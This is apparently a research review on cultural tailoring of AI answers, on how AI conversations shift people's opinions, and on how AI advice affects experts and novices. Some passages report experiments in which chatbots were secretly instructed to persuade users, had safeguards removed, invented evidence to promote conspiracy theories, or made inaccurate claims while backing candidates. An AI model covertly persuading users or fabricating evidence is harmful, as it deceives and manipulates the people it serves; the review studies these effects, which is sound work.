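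Developers could also recruit raters from more countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human feedback reflects the cultural backgrounds of the people who give it. But raters from different cultures often disagree, and a model trained on their average preference might suit none of them. Training separate versions for different cultures would avoid this but cost more. There is little evidence yet on how well either approach works.

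A developer could localize its AI system automatically, using a user's location or language to decide which culture to tailor answers to. Users then wouldn't have to describe their cultural background, but they may not know the answers have been tailored, and location is a poor guide to culture for migrants and travellers. Published audits mostly use prompts that researchers wrote, so they provide little evidence of how companies' own localization changes the answers people get.

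### One default or many?

Critics of adapting models to a user's culture argue that it stereotypes people. Durmus and colleagues found that asking a model to answer from a country's perspective could produce stereotyped justifications. National averages can also mislead a model about individuals. If 80% of a country's people call religion very important, a model that assumes every user there does will misjudge one in five, and those users may already belong to a minority in their country. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) analyzes a related trade-off between matching a culture and preserving the diversity of answers.

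Adapting a model to a country's public opinion can also lead it to repeat official views. In the World Values Survey, people in China report unusually high trust in institutions, which GPT-5.4 failed to predict. A developer could adjust the model to match these answers, but they may partly reflect a controlled press or caution in front of an interviewer, and the survey's latest wave ended in 2022. Models can also be compared with standards other than public opinion. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared models' answers with WEIRD countries' values, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters.

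The case against a single default is that it isn't neutral. A system that suggests Christmas first to every Indian has already chosen a culture for them, and hundreds of millions of people may get the same choice. Those whose culture matches the default never notice it, while others have to correct it or give in. (Whether this also wrongs them as knowers is a question for a later section.)

The evidence favours writing tools that adapt to their users, because experiments have shown that a mismatched default changes how people write. The tools should adapt to the individual rather than to nationality. A draft tuned to Japanese norms would move an outspoken Japanese employee away from her own style, just as a direct draft would move her less outspoken colleagues away from theirs. A tool that learned from each person's previous emails would avoid both problems.

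The case for adaptation is weaker on contested moral questions, where a guess about someone's nationality can decide which arguments they hear. The table shows that some models are better at predicting a population's views than at speaking for it, so a model could describe local views instead of adapting its answer to them. If a user asks whether an elderly parent should move into a care home, the model could describe how families in the user's country and elsewhere tend to see the question, mention that they disagree among themselves, and ask what matters most to the user's family. This answer would be longer, and its account of local opinion could still be wrong, but the user could see that account and object to it.

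## Do some people change their minds more than others after talking to AI?

People differ a good deal in how much talking to AI changes their minds, but age, race and political party have rarely explained the difference. Trust in AI, existing views and the issue under discussion have mattered more. Most experiments are too small to detect modest differences between groups, so a finding of "no significant difference" often doesn't rule out a modest one.

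### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a language model. Participants were randomly assigned either to a model instructed to argue for a particular position or to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Without the persuasion, the two groups' average final ratings would have been about the same, so the difference between them measures the conversation's effect.

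The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's opinions by 9.4 points. Models persuaded best when they supplied many facts. Those told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Most such experiments measure opinions, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too.

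An average of 9.4 points may hide large differences between people. To test whether a trait such as education is a moderator, researchers estimate the effect separately in each group and subtract one from the other:

**difference in effect = (treated − control among graduates) − (treated − control among non-graduates)**

If the conversation moves graduates by 8 points and non-graduates by 12, the difference is −4 points. Comparing the two groups' final opinions would not measure this difference, because the groups may have disagreed from the start.

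A moderator test, which checks whether an effect varies with a trait such as education, can show who changes their minds more without showing why. Researchers can randomly assign who talks to an AI, but not who has a degree. If non-graduates change their minds more, the cause might be their age, their income or their inexperience with chatbots.

### Why group differences are hard to detect

Every estimated effect contains some random error, and subtracting one estimate from another combines their errors. Suppose an experiment has N participants, half of them in the control group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. Then:

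**standard error of the main effect = 2σ ÷ √N**

**standard error of the difference between two equal groups = 4σ ÷ √N**

The error in the difference between two groups is double the error in the main effect. Each group contains only half the participants, which makes the error in its effect √2 times larger, and combining two such errors multiplies it by √2 again. Halving the error takes four times as many people. If the difference between groups is also only half the size of the main effect, the error has to halve again, so the experiment needs 4 × 4 = 16 times the sample.

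If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between two equal groups takes about 2,000 people, and a 2-point difference about 12,500. Unequal groups require larger samples, almost 5,600 people for the 5-point difference if one group is only a tenth of the sample. Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring opinions before the conversation as well as after it, but detecting a difference between equal groups that is half the size of the average effect still takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

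Researchers also commonly mistake chance results for real differences between people. A researcher who tests six traits that make no difference has about a 26% chance of finding at least one "significant" result if the tests are independent. Careful researchers therefore publish their planned tests before collecting the data (preregistration) and apply a stricter threshold for significance when they run many tests.

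### Why did Canadians and Poles move more than Americans?

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run during three national election campaigns. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 100-point scale, then exchanged messages with an AI model that supported one of the candidates. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

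The table gives the gap in final preferences between people who talked to models on opposite sides, after accounting for their initial preferences. The range is the 95% confidence interval, which reflects random error.

| Country | Candidates | Effect (points) | Range | Effect when the model avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris and Trump | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Not tested |
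| Canada | Carney and Poilievre | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 2.2 |

The American effect was less than a third the size of the other two, and the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. It could reflect differences in the study design, the campaign or the people.

Half the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, while the Canadian and Polish ones were about a policy issue that the participant had picked as most important. In the United States, policy conversations had an effect of about 3.8 points, compared with 2 for personality, so comparing only policy conversations narrows the gap between the countries only slightly. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, at least within Canada, where GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models had similar effects.

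The model's instructions mattered much more. When researchers told the model not to use facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Canadians talking to a model told not to use facts changed their views about as much as Americans discussing policy with a model that could use them. People in two countries could therefore seem to differ in how easily they are persuaded because researchers had prompted the models differently.

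The campaigns also differed. By the autumn of 2024, Trump had been a candidate, president or former president for nine years, and nearly all Americans had an opinion of him. Mark Carney had become leader of Canada's Liberal Party only weeks before the Canadian vote. In the American experiment, initial preferences accounted for most of the variation in final ones. The statistical model, which also included the treatment, explained 94% of the variation in the United States, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. American opinions were therefore more fixed, or at least more spread out towards the ends of the scale.

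Another experiment by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, provides the best evidence that Americans are not unusually hard to persuade. Among the 193 participants without an extreme initial view, those who talked to a model arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to a model arguing against it. That is more than twice the Canadian or Polish effect, although those averages include people with extreme views. Americans evidently change their views a lot on some subjects, so the campaign is a better explanation than national character.

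No experiment here put the same issue to people in all three countries with the same instructions, so this is still not a clean test. Culture or trust in AI could explain part of the gap, but only an experiment that did this could measure how much.

Differences within a country also need careful interpretation. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters by almost four points, while a pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters by just over two. Trump supporters may have been more open to persuasion, or Harris may have been easier to argue for because people knew less about her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also points out that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Voters who moved by the same amount could therefore have taken in different numbers of false claims.

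### Traits that made no clear difference

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested more systematically whether some people change their minds more than others. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a model. The researchers told some models to argue for one side. They told others only to stay on topic and behave naturally, but had chosen these models because they leaned left or right on that subject in earlier tests.

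Across conversations, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side. The researchers preregistered five traits that might make people more or less receptive: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, and the range of news a person follows. None had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. People more interested in politics seemed to be persuaded more by models that behaved naturally but less by models that argued a side, which is the kind of inconsistent pattern that chance produces.

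These results are good evidence against very large differences, such as an effect confined to people who ignore the news, but weaker evidence against moderate ones. This is because the average effect was small, and the outcome was a single choice between support and opposition, which doesn't show whether people became less certain without changing sides.

The effect of a sixth trait was still statistically significant after correction. People's views moved about 6 points less when the model argued against their own party's side. The researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had pointed in the opposite direction, so they think the result needs to be replicated.

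In *The persuasive power of large language models …* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated a chatbot and changed their minds by about the same amount whether it was introduced as the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants trusted the Chinese chatbot's intentions less than the American one's, but not its competence.

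Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. People who scored high on it changed their views less in general, but the Chinese label didn't make them noticeably more resistant. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect whether the label's effect changed by more than a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of narcissism. In this design, that is conventionally called a small moderator effect, but a real difference half that size could still matter.

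Studies that tailor arguments to the user provide indirect evidence. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailoring can work only if different groups respond differently to the same message, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models information about the user, which sometimes included age, gender and party. Together these added 0.4 points to the effect, and none added more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If old and young voters needed very different arguments, tailoring should have helped more. But these results don't rule out that some people are easier to persuade with any argument.

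### How existing views matter

People's initial opinions have a more visible effect. In the British experiments, participants who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 across all participants. This is partly because someone who already rates a statement at 95 can move up by only 5 points.

The same limit appeared when Lin and colleagues asked Trump supporters how likely they were to vote. Among those not already certain to vote, the likelihood was 4.0 points higher after talking to a pro-Trump model than after talking to a pro-Harris one. Among those who began at 100%, the difference was 0.8 points. A study that compared these two groups without considering the limit could mistakenly conclude that the second group was more stubborn, when its members had no room to raise their answers.

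This limit may also help reconcile the British result with the American finding that people moved less when a model argued against their party. A firm opponent of a tax rise who goes from 10 to 25 on a 100-point scale has moved a long way, but would still answer "oppose" in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues. Someone near the middle can change their answer with a much smaller shift.

Strong prior belief in a conspiracy theory doesn't necessarily stop people from changing their minds. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who already suspected a conspiracy, within days of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Talking to a model that argued against the conspiracy theory reduced belief by about 7 points on a 100-point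 scale, compared with talking to a model about something else.

In the experiment after the Kirk killing, people who initially believed the theories more strongly changed their minds more. Belief fell by about 1.6 points more for each extra 10 points of initial belief. The Trump experiment, which had fewer than half as many participants, showed no such pattern. Neither experiment showed a reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much belief fell, although Republicans initially believed the theories more strongly.

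### Do warnings of political bias protect people?

A person's opinion of an AI system can affect how much they learn from it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds over three rounds of messages.

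Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely abandoned the view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one.

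People who received the warning wrote more and argued more, so it didn't make them lose interest. The warning's effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, or with people's trust in AI, strength of partisanship or self-reported knowledge of the topic.

Voters of both parties respond to such warnings in the same way, but if one party's voters hear them more often, AI may correct fewer of their mistakes. Among participants who had read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their side, perhaps because they had heard more complaints about "woke AI".

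The model in this experiment was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning left people with less accurate beliefs. The same suspicion would help someone whose chatbot was repeating propaganda, but a general warning of bias doesn't help people tell these cases apart.

People who saw the Chinese label learned where the system came from and had to decide for themselves whether that mattered, while people who saw the warning were told directly that the system was biased against their side. The experiments also differed in topic and size, so we can't conclude from them that people will ignore a chatbot's nationality in a debate about, say, Taiwan.

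### AI can raise false beliefs as well as lower them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some people change their minds more than others. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Because everyone started out unsure, the researchers could compare the effects of arguing for and against a theory without also comparing committed believers with committed sceptics.

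The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On average, belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. Some people moved much more than average. When the model argued against the theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When the model had argued for a theory, a later correction brought belief below its starting level.

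Costello and colleagues then pooled the experiments and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many traits at once for those that predict the size of the effect. They measured how movable each person was by estimating how much their belief in a theory would differ depending on whether they heard the case for it or against it. This gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter.

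Attitudes to AI were the strongest personal predictors of how much people changed their minds. The gap was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of more frequent use. More educated people were slightly more resistant, by 1.6 points. Women changed their minds somewhat more than men, mainly when the model argued against a theory. Party, conservatism, religiosity, race and age were not reliable predictors.

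Trust in AI is associated with changing one's mind more, and frequent use with changing it less. The Reuters Institute's survey found that people who get news from chatbots trust them far more than other people do, which suggested that the people most exposed to AI would also be the easiest to persuade. If the two associations add up, someone one standard deviation above average on both would move only about 1 point more than average. Heavy users may have learned when a chatbot is unreliable, but the study can't establish this because it didn't assign people to use AI more.

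Trust in AI mattered in the conspiracy experiments but not in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues. The conspiracy experiments were better able to detect a difference because they had more participants, produced much larger shifts, and recorded each person's belief on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Lin and colleagues also used causal forests to look for the traits that mattered most to how much people moved. Trust in AI came first in Canada, where more trusting people moved more, while age came first in Poland, where older people moved less. These searches were exploratory, and the difference between countries is a reason to treat age in particular with caution.

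The choice of model mattered far more than any of these traits. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four leading models to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14.0, a difference of 37 points. Instructions mattered too. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, less than before, but could still lower belief about as much as before. Two equally trusting people could therefore end up with very different beliefs because they used different systems.

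### What similar effects do and don't imply

If everyone has the same conversation with AI and it changes their beliefs by the same amount, existing gaps between groups remain. In the assassination experiments, Republicans started out believing the conspiracy theories more than Democrats did. The model reduced belief by about the same amount in both parties, so both became more accurate but Republicans still believed the theories more. Learning may follow a similar pattern. Karell and colleagues found that AI summaries improved recall across demographic groups, an encouraging sign that the benefits aren't limited to well-educated people.

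Outside experiments, some groups use AI far more than others, so their beliefs can change more even if each conversation has the same effect on everyone. Experiments remove this difference in use by giving everyone in the treatment group the same kind of conversation.

Experiments with openly persuasive chatbots also make persuasion look more common than it is. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some voters, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten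 times as much.

Four in ten people in the secret group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, and the rest mostly saw it mentioned in passing. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the topic later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't clearly change more. Multiplying a survey experiment's effect by the number of conversations would therefore overstate the influence on heavy users, at least for passing remarks.

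Velez and colleagues found no significant difference between people who trusted the chatbot and those who did not, but their study was too small to rule one out. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations in the first group and 0.021 in the second. With two equal groups, a sample of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, three times the average effect. The study was therefore unlikely to detect a difference even if trust had doubled the chatbot's effect.

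Most chatbots have no instructions to persuade anyone. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, the models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on users' positions (−0.2 percentage points). These models are the closest match to the slanted systems that audit studies describe. The results rule out a large effect from one short conversation about a familiar American issue, but not an effect on subjects people know little about or from years of use. The responses of Americans with firm views on gun control are also a poor guide to how a reader in Turkmenistan might respond to a favourable account of a distant ministry.

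That reader is missing from nearly all of this research. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in Britain through Prolific, a website where people complete studies for money, and most other samples were American. Even samples described as representative can leave people out. Liu and colleagues matched their sample to the American population by age, sex and ethnicity, but 53% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 37% of the population. Only about three of the 403 participants had not finished high school.

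Recruiting more people from the same websites would make the existing estimates more precise, but would still miss people who rarely go online, read with difficulty or speak a language that few researchers use. Weighting can't fix this either, because three people are too few to represent everyone who left school early. The evidence that age, race and party make little difference therefore applies to people who are comfortable typing to a chatbot for several minutes. It also comes mostly from questions on which participants had no special training. These experiments have not tested whether the effects are similar for people with little schooling or people in poorer countries.

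## Do experts and laypeople fare differently?

Most persuasion experiments ask for opinions on political statements, which takes no training. On tasks that do require training, such as reading mammograms, AI often improves novices' results at least as much as experts', but it misleads novices more when it is wrong. Novices can also use AI to produce good work that they don't understand. Evidence on whether AI makes experts lose their skills is mixed.

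### Two opposed predictions

AI may help novices most because it supplies knowledge they lack. A junior doctor who has never seen a rare disease can learn a lot from a list of possible diagnoses, while a specialist may have already thought of them all. If novices do benefit most, AI should narrow the knowledge gap between them and experts.

Alternatively, AI may help experts most because they know what to ask, which details to include and which answers to reject. A patient might tell a chatbot about a headache but not about the stiff neck that would make a doctor suspect meningitis. If experts do benefit most, AI should widen knowledge gaps, as Tichenor and colleagues expected newspapers to do.

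Most experiments can't settle whether experts and laypeople fare differently, because they score what people produce with AI's help, such as a report or a diagnosis. That score reflects both the person's ability and the system's, so a novice can match an expert without knowing any more than before. To find out what people understand, researchers have to test them afterwards without AI, or give them wrong advice and see whether they notice.

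### When everyone does the same task

Some of the best evidence that AI narrows gaps between more and less educated people comes from Argentina. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 adults on answering an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without it, people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated one, so the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.139.

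Researchers have found similar patterns in other jobs. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes a study of over 5,000 customer-support agents, where AI helped less experienced agents resolve 30% more issues per hour. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. AI improved the work of weaker management consultants by about 43% and that of stronger ones by 17%.

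The results for doctors are less uniform. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not gain significantly, probably because they had little room to improve. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, and the two gains did not differ significantly. Because the doctors saw each case twice, part of both gains may come from the second look.

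In some settings, AI has helped strong performers more than weak ones. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs business advice from AI. The advice had no significant effect on revenue or profit on average, but it helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. In a university debating competition, more able participants gained more from AI. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones.

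These tasks may demand more of the user than the one in the Argentine experiment, where the researchers chose the problem and supplied all the information needed to solve it. An entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and whether the advice suits the business, and a debater has to respond to unexpected arguments.

Lichtinger warns against drawing conclusions about inequality from experiments that give everyone the same task, because people in different jobs do different work. The same caution applies to conclusions about gaps in knowledge, because groups also differ in what they ask chatbots about.

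### Can people get the right answer out of a chatbot?

Members of the public often fail to benefit from a model's medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than a control group that could use any other source. Some users left out important details, and others didn't include the right condition in their answers even when the chatbot had mentioned it.

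Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

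People may benefit more from a system that takes less skill to use. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses without waiting for a question. Thirteen Spanish family doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of simulated consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The study's design favours AI more than the GPT-4 trial's did, because the doctors could not consult any references when they worked without the assistant. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

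Learners can gain much more. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model included the correct diagnosis in their top five suggestions in 91.2% of answers, compared with 47.1% for students without one. The students with AI spent longer on each case (505 seconds rather than 287), so they weren't just copying the first answer to save time.

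### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when one's own judgement or evidence should have overruled it. Researchers usually test for it by adding errors to the advice.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with a correct or incorrect AI estimate of the cancer risk. Ten were advanced trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging. The table shows the percentage of correct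 assessments in the first experiment and of correct decisions about next steps in the second.

| Study | Doctors | AI right | AI wrong | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 59.9 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 56.5 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 36.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage trainees | 77.3 | 45.3 | 32.0 |
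| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees | 90.7 | 89.3 | 1.4 |

Correct advice can hide a large difference in skill. In the mammogram experiment, the least and most experienced radiologists were less than 3 percentage points apart in accuracy when the advice was right and about 26 points apart when it was wrong. A hospital that checked only cases where the advice was right might conclude that they were equally good.

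The trainees' confidence in the AI helps explain the difference between the groups. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage trainees' median confidence in it was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for advanced trainees, who evidently recognized many of the errors. But each group had only ten people, and they read descriptions rather than images. The error rate in the mammogram experiment was also far higher than in systems hospitals use, so neither study can show how much harm automation bias does in practice.

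Neither study tested the doctors without AI, so neither can show whether they would have been better off alone. That depends on how often the advice is right:

**accuracy with AI = share of advice that is right × accuracy when it is right + share that is wrong × accuracy when it is wrong**

Suppose inexperienced radiologists working alone would get 60% of cases right and very experienced ones 75% (both figures are invented). With the accuracy rates in the table, AI would help the inexperienced if it was right more than 67% of the time, but the very experienced only if it was right more than 80% of the time. The inexperienced would lose more from wrong advice but also gain more from correct advice, so both predictions about novices and experts can hold for the same system. If the AI was right 95% of the time, the accuracy gap between the groups would shrink from 15 points to about 4, though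 the inexperienced would still make far more mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong.

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell well below their unaided level when the AI's recommendations were incorrect.

A course in using AI doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. Those who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three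 of the cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

Doctors can agree with a wrong AI suggestion without having deferred to it. Cusacovich and colleagues recorded their AI assistant's suggestions even when doctors couldn't see them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they couldn't. This difference was not statistically significant, and much of the agreement evidently came from doctors and the AI making the same mistake independently. Doctors also defer to other people. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human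 expert.

Experts may also reject advice that would have helped them. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people in the "perceived expert" group who received continuous AI advice accepted 56.7% of it at first and 41.4% later. When the AI sometimes declined to advise, experts' acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, and their final answers were more often correct. Non-experts showed no such benefit. Experts may therefore stay more attentive to an AI system that declines to answer when it can't help than to one that always answers.

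Part of the difference between people may come from how well they know their own limits. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites work by Caplin and colleagues in which AI helped less able people more, but among people of equal ability, its value depended on how accurately they judged that ability. A specialist who overrates her own judgement will reject good advice, while an overconfident novice may see no need to check.

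### Good work without understanding

People can complete a task with AI without being able to explain what they have made. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Everyone used the same AI agent, a system that can carry out many steps of a job by itself. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. An agent working from the instructions alone would invent a substitute measure of leaving from some of the data and then "predict" it from the same data, so the resulting accuracy of around 90% meant almost nothing.

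Novices completed more of the task than experts but understood less of it. On questions about their own work, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. One of ten novices could explain which information their model used, compared with four of seven experts. Two designers with little experience of data science completed every part of the task but scored zero for understanding.

Experts benefited from their expertise only if they used it. Three of the eight experts also scored zero, including one who handed all the work to the agent and ran out of time to review it. Across both groups, people with high understanding had completed an average of 30% of the task, compared with 76% for people with low understanding. The short time limit probably strengthened this trade-off, since people had to choose between finishing the work and checking it. The sample was tiny, and Ma and colleagues present their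 results as hypotheses for larger studies.

People who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their work afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier study of software developers who thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower. The medical students, however, became more confident after using a model and also gave far more correct diagnoses.

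The evidence on what people retain is better. After the email task in Argentina, Cruces and colleagues asked everyone follow-up questions about the problem, which they had to answer without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so AI had not harmed their understanding. But they still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had used it. In a second version of the paper, Cruces and colleagues report that people who used the assistant heavily did well on the task however little effort they made, but did much better on the follow-up questions only if they had also worked hard. These questions came immediately after the task, so they don't measure what anyone remembered a week later.

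AI can help people learn if it frees time for reading and thinking. Contractor and Reyes ran a randomized experiment with 210 undergraduates over two sessions and found that access to AI improved learning. According to Reyes, students with access spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information, and they found learning more enjoyable. A student who used the saved time for something else would probably learn less.

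### Do doctors lose skills after using AI?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. As Sánchez points out, the study had no control group, so differences in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

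A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Inexperienced doctors were those who had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

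| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

In the Norwegian study, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. A lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were 0.69 times the odds before, while the confidence intervals for the equivalent Norwegian figures run from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

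The timing could explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. AI may have made the Polish doctors temporarily less watchful without damaging their skill, though a patient whose doctor worked without AI that day would be affected the same either way. More than a year of practice during the study could also have hidden a small loss of skill among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who would normally have improved.

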